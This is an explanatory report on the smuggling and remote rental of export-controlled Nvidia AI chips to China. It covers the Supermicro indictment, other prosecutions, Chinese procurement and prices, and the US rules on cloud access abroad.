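In the best-known allegation, prosecutors say the defendants placed thousands of "dummy" servers, which looked like the real ones but did not work, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. Prosecutors say the real servers were already in China when Supermicro audited one warehouse in August 2025.

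Some of the same replicas allegedly appeared again when the US Commerce Department carried out an end-use check, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being used as declared. According to the US Department of Justice, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing for the visit by moving labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. DIGITIMES reported that one defendant also arranged for a "friendly" auditor to visit the data centres.

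An inspector who counts boxes and checks serial numbers against a sales list confirms only that the number of boxes and their labels match the list. The customer chooses the building, knows the date in advance, and can say that the machines are still packaged because a new data centre is waiting for power or cooling. That may well be true, so a warehouse full of idle servers does not prove smuggling.

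Still, the inspections seem to have been more than a formality, since people who expected no inspectors would not have paid for thousands of replica machines. Audits made the alleged scheme more expensive and riskier, and the preparations for them left video evidence that prosecutors could use.

### The December indictment

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that replaced the earlier one in the case and added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen, as a defendant. They allege that the servers went to China on behalf of customers including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company (US Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment*, 2026).

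Shao is the chief executive and owner of a Chinese electronics company that prosecutors describe as affiliated with both Megaspeed and the Chinese military, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). He allegedly paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged the servers' shipment to China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors also say he used his companies as fronts to hide who the orders were for, and that one of the companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

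The new allegations describe an attempt to get around a working compliance check. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that Supermicro put a hold on Megaspeed in or around late February 2025. Prosecutors say Sun told Liaw that Supermicro did not sell to Megaspeed because the firm would have failed the compliance checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and wrote in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer. If each server held the usual eight chips, the order was for more than 8,000 chips.

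On or about 1 April, Liaw thanked Shao in another message for "bringing big business". Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June. In July, according to Inquisitr's account of the indictment, Liaw told Shao that Supermicro was starting to take orders for Nvidia servers and urged him to order 256 quickly to "catch up the early market share".

Both companies had therefore blocked Megaspeed by name before that message. Such a block would not stop an order from a Japanese company unless someone connected that company to Megaspeed, and according to prosecutors, the people at Supermicro who knew of the connection were hiding it.

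Megaspeed is probably not Company-1, because Supermicro had blocked Megaspeed before the large shipments of April and May 2025, and in August it was still auditing servers sold to Company-1. The December charges seem to describe more customers and another buying channel within the same conspiracy.

Both announcements speak of three defendants, which has caused some confusion about who is charged with what. The case has involved four people:

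- **Liaw** has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. He was released on a $5 million bond, and the court at first set the trial for 2 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty*.
- **Sun** also pleaded not guilty at first. In October 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export control law, so he is not among the three defendants in the new indictment.
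- **Chang** is a fugitive.
- **Shao** is a fugitive too, and US authorities believe that he is in China.

Sun's plea strengthens the government's case because he has admitted to an export conspiracy, and prosecutors place him at the centre of the scheme. The plea does not establish what Liaw knew or did. Liaw's trial may be the first time a defence lawyer challenges this evidence before a jury.

Supermicro is not a defendant. Supermicro (2026) says that in March it put the two employees on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. In December it blamed "three rogue individuals" for getting around its compliance process and said it had blocked Megaspeed since February 2025, The Straits Times reported.

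The hold on Megaspeed supports Supermicro's account. But Liaw was a co-founder and director, and under BIS's guidance a company cannot always disclaim its employees' knowledge. Supermicro had also broken export rules before, pleading guilty in 2006 over computer parts that had gone to Iran. Whether it faces a civil penalty this time may depend on how much its other managers knew about Company-1, and on why an audit found the replicas in place but did not detect that they were fake.

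### Megaspeed as a landlord and as an alleged channel

Megaspeed buys AI servers, installs them in data centres and rents out their computing power. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products, and that its data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China remotely. US export controls did not normally prohibit such rentals at the time. Prosecutors now say that servers were also physically shipped to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, which would be smuggling.

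Smuggling servers to China and legally serving Chinese customers through the cloud are hard to tell apart from outside because both begin with the same purchase. A cloud company has a legitimate reason to order thousands of servers. It has real data centres to show visitors, and before November 2026 it could serve Chinese customers openly. Suppose one buys 1,000 servers, installs 600 in Malaysia and sends 400 to Shenzhen. An inspector who visits the data centre would find a working business with Chinese users and no violation. Finding the missing 400 would require a list of the company's purchases from every supplier and a count of the machines at every site, including those still in boxes.

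Huang said that Nvidia had blacklisted Megaspeed for refusing to open some boxes, according to a Fortune report linked by Oreskovic. He also told Congress that Nvidia had developed no evidence of diversion. The two statements are compatible, since a refusal to open boxes is a good reason to stop selling to a customer but does not prove where the servers went. A supplier can be far from proving diversion even when it knows the customer and has visited its sites.

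The indictment does not charge Megaspeed, although US authorities have been investigating the company since 2024. Megaspeed says it never employed Shao or authorised him to act for it, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed distances itself from Chinese CEO accused in scheme* (2026). It called anything he did in its name "entirely unrelated to the company", threatened to sue him, and promised to cooperate with the US government. It had earlier said that its business was lawful and it was conducting an internal investigation.

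This defence leaves the facts open to dispute. Prosecutors have published messages in which Liaw named Megaspeed as the real buyer, and they say that Shao sent him a group photograph that included the company's former chief executive. The messages show what Liaw believed, or was willing to write. To prove that Megaspeed itself ordered the servers, prosecutors would want evidence from inside the company, such as payments, contracts or delivery records.

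Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government, and prosecutors do not accuse the company or Huang of taking part. Huang promised lawmakers he would "get to the bottom" of whether Megaspeed had diverted chips. In early December, Nvidia delayed its quarterly report while it examined possible export control violations and reviewed its disclosures, according to The Straits Times.

Huang has acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive and testified that it continued after Nvidia had stopped supplying the company. The affair is relevant to chip sales as a conflict of interest, because Huang headed the supplier and the executive had run a customer under federal investigation. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

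### The other prosecutions

The Los Angeles case was one of the first large smuggling cases to become public. Prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals, from Pasadena and El Monte, with exporting Nvidia chips to China between October 2022 and July 2025 (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, *5G CATS*, 2026). According to the complaint, a US export control officer in Singapore tried to trace one large order from 2023 but could not confirm that the chips had arrived, and the supposed customer did not exist at the address given. The arrests came almost two years later.

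In January 2026, a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in Los Angeles to conspiring to export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" to China (Clough, 2026, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*). The court, charge and value all match the August case, so this person was probably one of its two defendants.

In the Florida case, which involves less money, prosecutors say the group exported 400 A100s in late 2024 and early 2025, then tried to export ten computers containing H100s and a separate batch of 50 H200s. Law enforcement stopped both later shipments.

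In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors also charged two other men, one of whom ran a Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company. Prosecutors announced the case on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump decided to allow H200 sales.

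In another case, from March 2026, the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* announced charges against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. They had allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company to send to China through Thailand. The allegation is that they tried to get the chips, so it doesn't show that any reached China.

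On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment concerns more than $300 million of servers that allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user papers, according to Rajaraman and colleagues. Some contained A100s and H100s, and others contained RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s, which are Nvidia gaming cards that exceed the main TPP threshold and can be used for AI work. Smugglers have more places to buy gaming cards than data-centre servers, because gaming cards are sold through a much larger and looser retail market.

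In February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would use the servers. The government said the case involved about $390 million of Dell and Supermicro servers, which had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips. The government did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

That uncertainty would be a serious problem in an American export case, where prosecutors must prove a forbidden destination or user. A fraud case in Singapore can rest on the false statement to the supplier, wherever the servers ended up, and does not require Singapore to enforce American export law. But the charge depends on the seller having been deceived. If the seller's staff knew the truth, as prosecutors allege of the Supermicro managers, the fraud becomes harder to prove.

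| Case | Value | Chips | Transit countries | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | About $390 million of servers | Possibly Nvidia chips; models not public | Singapore, Malaysia | Three men charged with fraud in February 2025 |
| Los Angeles, August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | H100, RTX 4090 | Singapore, Malaysia | Two charged in August 2025; probably one guilty plea in January 2026 |
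| Florida, November 2025 | About $3.9 million in payments from China | A100 exported; H100 and H200 stopped | Malaysia, Thailand | Four charged in November 2025 |
| Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million exported or attempted | H100, H200 | Papers named third countries, including Thailand | One man and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025; two others charged |
| Supermicro, March and December 2026 | About $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million allegedly diverted in a few weeks | H200, B200 | Taiwan and an unnamed Southeast Asian country | One guilty plea; one defendant awaiting trial; two fugitives |
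| Zheng, Kelly and English, March 2026 | Millions of dollars sought | Controlled AI chips | Thailand | Three charged in March 2026 |
| Earthmade Computer, October 2026 | More than $300 million | A100, H100, RTX 4090, RTX 5090 | Malaysia, Singapore | Owner indicted and arrested in October 2026 |

The values do not add up to a meaningful total. The Florida figure counts money received, the Texas figure includes attempts, and the larger Supermicro figure counts everything that one customer bought. Some of the Singapore servers could also belong to a scheme that American prosecutors have charged separately.

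### What the cases cannot show about undetected smuggling

Every case in the table except Singapore's involves defendants, companies or goods within reach of American investigators. The defendants lived in California, Texas or Florida, worked for an American manufacturer, or bought from American suppliers. A group that bought servers in Taiwan, paid through banks in Asia and never sent an employee to the United States would be harder to find and arrest, so such groups could be common even though few cases involve them.

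The cases also become public long after the shipments. The Los Angeles exports allegedly began in October 2022 and became public almost three years later. The large Supermicro shipments were made in spring 2025, and the first charges came the following March. Rajaraman and colleagues note that investigators in these cases pieced together the diversion from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. Smuggling that started in the summer of 2026 would probably not have reached a court by December, so the lack of charges over the newest chips is not evidence that nobody smuggles them.

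An increase in cases can mean more smuggling or more investigators looking for it. Publicized cases also skew toward large ones with good evidence, because prosecutors have limited time and prefer those. Airport officials may seize a few chips from someone's suitcase without issuing a press release. Court filings show only the methods that investigators uncovered, and smugglers who hide their tracks better may use others.

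Analysts also can't tell from prosecutions what share of smuggling gets caught, which is the number they most need. If investigators uncover half of all smuggled chips by value, the $510 million in known diversions implies a total of about $1 billion. If they uncover one twentieth, the total is about $10 billion.

The scale of chip smuggling is highly uncertain. Rajaraman and colleagues cite an estimate that about $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. The Supermicro defendants allegedly moved more than half that value in roughly three weeks, at or near the start of that period. Either this one scheme supplied a very large part of the market that spring, or the estimate was too low.

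## Who buys smuggled chips in China, and what do they pay?

Buying Nvidia chips is not illegal in China, as Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Semiconductors Export Blocked by China* notes. Dealers can therefore advertise smuggled servers once they have crossed the border, and public universities publish what they pay for them. Private companies publish far less, so the best-documented purchases are small ones by universities. The largest buyers are probably companies that supply data centres.

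### From suitcases to racks

In 2023 and 2024, much of the visible trade was small. Couriers carried in a few chips at a time, and stalls in Shenzhen sold them. A Wall Street Journal investigation of July 2024, as summarised by Semafor, found a Chinese student who had earned $600 for carrying six Nvidia chips through Singapore customs. Each chip was worth tens of thousands of dollars. The Journal also found more than 70 distributors openly advertising what they said were Nvidia products, and some sold servers with eight high-end chips for about $300,000. These quantities could supply a start-up or a small research institute, but not a tech giant.

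By 2026 larger systems were turning up. According to Stan (2026), *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, Bloomberg found a rack of GB300s, among Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips, at a Shanghai site linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. A company called Shuoyao had pledged the rack as collateral for a $14 million loan. It described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". A lender that accepts such a rack as collateral presumably expects to be able to resell it.

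### The Financial Times investigation

In July 2025 the Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in three months. Rajaraman and colleagues cited this estimate. According to PC Gamer, the newspaper relied on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and several people with direct knowledge of the deals, and found no sign that Nvidia knew of the trade.

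Chinese distributors began selling B200s in May 2025, about a month after Washington restricted the weaker H20, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025). They sold to suppliers of data centres that served Chinese AI companies. H100s and H200s were also on sale. Kumar (2025), in *Over $1billion worth of Nvidia chips smuggled into China*, places sellers in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces.

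The Financial Times put the price of a server with eight B200s at 3 to 3.5 million yuan (up to about $489,000), which is roughly 50% more than in the United States. At the top price, $1 billion would buy about 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips. A signed contract is better evidence than an advertisement because it commits the parties to a price and quantity, but the seller may still fail to deliver. The estimate could also be too low, since the reporters probably did not see every contract.

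### Prices in 2025 and 2026

*How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* (Beven) cites an industry executive who gave a similar premium of 30–50% in 2025. By November 2026 the newest chips cost far more. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that dealers were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the US price. Buyers may well have paid less, since this is the top of a range of asking prices quoted days after the November rule took effect.

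Political Wire's *Top Nvidia Chips Are Still Being Sold in China* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that traders in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's huge electronics market, openly offered Nvidia chips alongside smartwatches and drones. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that one Shenzhen vendor said he also sold to Russians and Iranians.

Universities have paid much less for older chips. The prices below come from *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026), a republished report for which Reuters reviewed 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from 2026. The A800 is a version with slower links that Nvidia made for China. The dollar figures use the report's exchange rate of about 7.1 yuan to the dollar.

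| Buyer | Month in 2026 | Chips | Total (yuan) | Per chip (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | October | 2 H200 | 874,700 | 61,500 |
| Shenzhen University | September | 3 H100 | 769,800 | 36,100 |
| Beihang University | April | 4 A800 | 489,000 | 17,200 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | Not given | 4 A100 | 344,000 | 12,100 |
| A public institution in Shenzhen | January | 6 A100 | 484,800 | 11,400 |

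The H200s cost about twice the roughly $30,000 that a large customer might pay elsewhere. Buyers of two or three chips rarely get wholesale prices anywhere, so smuggling may not explain the whole difference.

Renting was much cheaper than buying. In January, Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts to rent servers with eight H200s each, at about 441,000 yuan per contract. If each contract covered one server, renting eight chips for seven months cost about as much as buying one chip. The contracts went to Chinese suppliers, but the records include little information about where the servers were.

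### What C4ADS found

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records in a study published in September 2026. It identified three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users:

- **Purchases by universities and research institutes.** They procured at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.
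- **Diversion through Southeast Asian trade networks.** C4ADS found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- **Companies with opaque ownership.** The example is Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China.

The evidence for the Megaspeed pathway is the weakest, though the sum is by far the largest. Importing chips into Southeast Asia was often lawful, and an owner's possible ties to China do not show where the chips went. BIS later acted on similar suspicions on 23 November 2026, when it put Megaspeed and six other entities in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). Megaspeed has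 denied wrongdoing.

The 50 diverted shipments averaged about $268,000, roughly the price of one server. Together with the university purchases, they total about $15 million over three years, while the Financial Times estimated $1 billion for three months. C4ADS wrote that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, because it counted only chips named in the documents it could find.

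The university purchases are useful mainly for showing how such deals work. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), an earlier C4ADS fact sheet, explains that buyers often include restricted chips in large orders for many products, which makes the chips harder for US officials to spot. Regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handle the sale. The buyers were in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing.

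One buyer was the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, which awarded a contract for four A100s to Unigroup Guoxin, which was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. C4ADS marks that tender as not yet awarded, so it isn't evidence that China has obtained the 12 chips.

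### Tenders, contracts and deliveries

A tender asks suppliers for offers, but there may be no supplier that can fill the order. An award is stronger evidence because it names a supplier and a price. Chinese law also requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil the order before announcing the winner, according to the Reuters report. Proving delivery would require further evidence, such as an acceptance record, a serial number or a research paper describing work done on the chips.

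News reports often cover different stages of procurement. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school was seeking to rent H200s, but Bloomberg could not tell whether the universities it had examined had obtained access to the chips. Reuters found in November that the school had already awarded its two rental contracts in January.

Even a proven delivery doesn't show that the chips were smuggled, because the dealer may have kept them from when they were legal to export. Nvidia could lawfully sell A100s to China until 2022 and A800s until late 2023. Reuters reviewed tenders in 2024 but could not determine whether the 11 little-known sellers had used old stock. Nvidia replied that the products had been widely available before the restrictions and that the sales were "a negligible fraction" of its business.

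Old stock cannot explain H200s bought before December 2025, because the US government had not yet approved any for China. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips* used more than 100 tenders and academic papers to show that grey-market dealers were already supplying them. The two H200s that Northwestern Polytechnical bought in October 2026 could have entered China under a licence. But AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) explains that the university has been on the Entity List since 2001 and that BIS normally refuses licences to supply it. Unless BIS made an exception, whoever supplied the university broke US rules, even if the chips were imported lawfully.

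### Military buyers

Northwestern Polytechnical, one of the buyers, does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites. At least six universities on the US blacklist have reported buying restricted Nvidia chips, two of them in the months before November 2026, according to a CNN investigation quoted in Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026).

The broadest study of military demand is by Costello (2026) of WireScreen, a company that analyses Chinese business records. He examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records involving 374 companies, and concluded that the controls had caused friction and shortages but had not stopped the People's Liberation Army from acquiring Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware, citing a New York Times article on the study, reported that about 500 of the records concerned attempts by military units to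 get Nvidia hardware. Some of these units worked on nuclear-explosion simulations, war games and cyberattacks.

The records show demand from almost every branch of the military, but those 500 attempts can't be counted as 500 violations. The records begin in 2019, three years before the chip controls, and some attempts may have failed. Not all suppliers were obscure. The Wire China found that at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia names as partners had won bids since 2022 from institutions on the Entity List, though some of the deals may not have included Nvidia products.

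### DeepSeek and other AI developers

In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, was using thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips. Its unnamed sources said workers installed the servers in data centres outside China, let inspectors see them, then took them apart and shipped the parts to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom datacenters" and called the idea "farfetched", but promised to pursue any tip. In February 2026 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government got this information.

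Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, by Will DePue, added technical evidence on 12 November 2026. Developers begin training by filling a model with random numbers, which the chip generates from a starting value called a seed. The arrangement of these numbers depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and training does not completely erase them. DePue searched for the combination of seed and chip that reproduced the traces left in published models.

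DePue matched six models released since April 2026 to Blackwell chips: two from DeepSeek, two from Moonshot AI, and one each from MiniMax and Ant Group. Earlier models from all four companies matched the older Hopper generation. The method was also correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. He estimated that each training run needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwells for two to three months.

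This makes it very likely that DeepSeek used Blackwells, which supports the central claim of the earlier reports. It doesn't show that anyone smuggled them, because the traces don't show where a chip was, and Chinese companies could normally rent Blackwells abroad without breaking US rules until November 2026. The claim that DeepSeek had the chips in China still depends on unnamed people, some of whom may have a political interest in the answer. Not every leading developer had switched to Blackwells. The newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu all matched Hopper.

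### The drawbacks of a smuggled chip

Nvidia told Reuters that building data centres with smuggled products was technically and financially inefficient because the company provides service and support only for authorised products, according to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs*. Nvidia has an interest in making smuggling look impractical, but the lack of support is a real problem because hardware often fails. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly half of them caused by faulty chips or their memory. At the same rate, a run on 2,000 chips would stop about 70 times in 75 days. An authorised customer can send a broken part back, while the owner of a smuggled server needs spares or a local repairer.

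GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent repair shops in China that salvage components from dead circuit boards of banned chips and modify others by hand. These shops may be enough for a laboratory with one server, but repair delays would be more expensive for a company in the middle of a long training run.

Building one large cluster is harder than collecting the same number of chips. A developer that wants 2,000 B200s needs 250 matching servers at about the same time, plus fast network switches, some of which are also export-controlled. Dealers who sell a few servers at a time may offer a mix of models and cannot promise when the next batch will arrive. The alleged Supermicro scheme would have solved this problem by moving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers in a few weeks.

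Cost alone did not rule out buying smuggled servers in 2025. At the highest price the Financial Times reported, those 250 servers would have cost about $122 million, about $40 million more than in the United States. At the highest asking price for B300s in November 2026, 250 servers would cost $850 million, which few Chinese start-ups could afford.

### What the Chinese authorities allow

Beijing wants its companies to buy domestic chips, but it has let public universities buy American ones and dealers sell them openly. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* describes October 2026 reports of B300s in the company's network. Nvidia responded that smuggling was "a drop in the bucket".

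The authorities have been stricter about large and visible imports. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips. That October the Financial Times reported that customs officers at major ports had begun checking shipments for Nvidia chips, including smuggled ones. A month later Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips. Beijing has also withheld approval for most of the H200s that Washington licensed in 2026.

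A plausible explanation is that a few thousand smuggled Blackwells help Chinese researchers without taking much business from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, while hundreds of thousands of licensed H200s would take much more. But no published policy makes this distinction, and local officials may just enforce the rules unevenly.

Some buyers seem to disguise what they want because of the preference for domestic chips. Between October and December 2025, Jilin University and several other buyers issued tenders for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory, according to Live in the Future's account of a Jamestown Foundation study. No Chinese chip in production had that much memory, but the H200 did. The label would make the purchase harder for American investigators to find and let the university tell Beijing that it had followed instructions.

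## How do Chinese companies rent restricted chips abroad?

A Chinese developer that wanted 2,000 Blackwell chips could rent them from a data centre in Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan instead of collecting smuggled servers a few at a time. It could send its training data to the data centre and take the finished model home. US export rules normally allowed this until 19 November 2026, and it was the largest legal gap in the controls.

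### The opinions of 2009 and 2014

The gap is much older than the chip controls. In October 2008 an inquirer wrote to BIS to ask how the EAR applied to companies that let customers run programs on their computers over the internet. BIS (2009) replied in January with an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the rules to the facts the inquirer described. It concluded that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR".

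BIS reasoned that the EAR control the movement of goods, software and technology, and that a company renting out computing time sends its customer none of these, since the computer stays where it is. BIS added that providers did not have to ask about a customer's nationality and did not become exporters when a customer sent the results of its work abroad.

Under limits set by BIS, a provider that sends controlled software to a customer has exported it, and manuals or instructions that are not public can count as controlled technology. A US person (roughly, a citizen, a permanent resident, an American company or anyone in the United States) also needs a licence for any service they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, including China, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere.

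In 2009 BIS already had a way to control remote use of some exported computers. They went abroad under a licence exception that barred nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using them, even over a network. BIS decided that this ban did not apply in a cloud where nobody could tell which machine a user was on, but that it still applied where the machine could be identified. BIS could have put similar conditions on AI chips. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, writes that BIS had not historically used this authority against foreign data centres. One practical obstacle was that most buyers in Malaysia or Japan needed no licence, so BIS had nothing to attach a condition to.

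BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concerned online shops whose customers use software in the cloud without downloading it. The agency followed its earlier reasoning that a foreign user who sends data to an American server and gets processed data back has not received the software, so nobody has exported it. But BIS acknowledged that such an exchange might export technology. DeButts (2014), writing on a technology-law blog, counted the 2014 opinion as BIS's third on cloud services and thought it completed the agency's guidance for providers.

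Neither opinion was about AI clusters. The 2009 letter described a shared pool of machines whose owner could not see what customers ran on them, and BIS warned that different facts might lead to a different answer. A five-year lease of an entire cluster to one known company is a very different arrangement, but the central reasoning still applies because the tenant receives no chip. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, treats the two opinions as the reason data centres could lawfully serve customers in China.

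A better objection concerns the original shipment of chips to the data centre, which neither opinion discussed. That shipment is plainly an export or a reexport, and since 2023 it has needed a licence if the chips were for a company headquartered in China. If an operator buys a cluster for one Chinese tenant, the tenant is arguably the real end user. BIS did not act on that reading. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of BIS's November rule, distinguished sales to Chinese companies, which already needed a licence, from remote access, which the rule was now restricting. But Morrison Foerster warns that the document makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier rentals, so operators cannot be sure that BIS regards all their old contracts as lawful.

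### The May 2025 guidance

BIS (2025) narrowed the earlier opinions on 13 May 2025 in a policy statement about training AI models. It listed three activities that may need a licence if the person involved knows that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction:

- supplying advanced chips to a data-centre company, knowing that it will use them to train models for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country
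- transferring chips that are already in a data centre to a new user or use, with the same knowledge
- providing support or services, as a US person, that may help to train a model for such a company

The rule therefore applies only if a supplier knows both that the customer is Chinese and that the model has a forbidden purpose. It did not cover training a shopping assistant for Alibaba, but would have covered training a model to analyse intercepted messages for the Chinese military.

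Lawyers still advised caution. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* called training AI models for a Chinese customer a red flag in itself, which a supplier would have to investigate. Miller & Chevalier, another law firm, thought the statement put data-centre operators on notice that Chinese customers might be training military models, which could let BIS later treat the operators as having known.

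Tan notes that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, although they technically could. In 2009 BIS had told providers that they need not ask a customer's nationality, but it now told chip suppliers that they must not "self-blind" to avoid a licence requirement. It also said it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support military intelligence or weapons work, even if they had broken no rule.

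### How a rental deal works

An operator about to spend $100 million on servers wants to know that someone will rent them, so it often signs up a customer, which may be Chinese, before it orders. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years. Much faster chips come out every couple of years, so a lease that long may cover most of a chip's useful life.

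The operator then buys the servers in its own name. It cannot be a Chinese company or its subsidiary, because the headquarters test would apply to the purchase. As TechSpot explains, the rules did not stop non-Chinese operators in permitted countries from buying advanced Nvidia chips and reselling access to them. Unlike a front company, the operator keeps the chips and does not need to lie about where they are.

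The servers sit in the operator's building, and the tenant's engineers log in from China or from a local office. They install their own software, load their data and start the training run. The operator handles power, cooling and repairs, and can send faulty parts back to the manufacturer. This is an important advantage over a smuggled cluster, which has no official support.

Both the data and the finished model can travel over the network or on hard drives. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary drive. The AI Diffusion Rule contained a control on the weights of some advanced models, but BIS never enforced it, so the tenant could normally take its own model home without a licence.

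Small changes to the deal could make it illegal. The table shows how the rules applied to a data centre in Malaysia before 19 November 2026.

| Arrangement | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian operator owns H100s and rents them to a Chinese company | Normally no | The tenant receives no chip |
| The Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buys the H100s and keeps them in the same building | Yes | The buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China |
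| A data-centre operator with a Chinese parent buys the H100s to rent out | Yes | The headquarters test applies to operators too |
| The Malaysian operator sells the servers to its Chinese tenant when the lease ends | Yes | The sale is an in-country transfer to a Chinese company |
| A supplier delivers chips knowing that the tenant will train a model for Chinese military intelligence | Yes | The end use is forbidden |
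| The operator sends the servers to China | Yes | The shipment is a reexport |

The first three arrangements differ in their purchase contracts and ownership records, which may be in several countries, so an inspector could not tell them apart by looking at the racks.

### Hard drives in Malaysia

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a Wall Street Journal story (Huang and Lin, 2025), describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of data for training an AI model, including spreadsheets, pictures and video. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, or about 2,400 chips if each server held eight. The engineers planned to build the model there and take it home.

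Tom's Hardware, in *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*, put the total at 4.8 petabytes by assuming each drive held 80 terabytes. No hard drive sold at the time had that capacity, so the Journal's 80-terabyte figure must refer to a whole batch of drives.

The engineers carried the 80 terabytes on drives because they expected a large network transfer to attract attention unless they did it slowly, according to Tom's Hardware. At one gigabit per second, the transfer would have taken a little over a week. The engineers split the drives between four people to avoid alarming Malaysian customs and immigration officers.

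The company also took care over who signed the lease. For an earlier training run, it had used a subsidiary registered in Singapore. When Singapore began to scrutinise AI chips more closely, the Malaysian data centre asked the company to register a company in Malaysia instead. This made no difference under the headquarters test, but it made the Chinese customer harder to notice.

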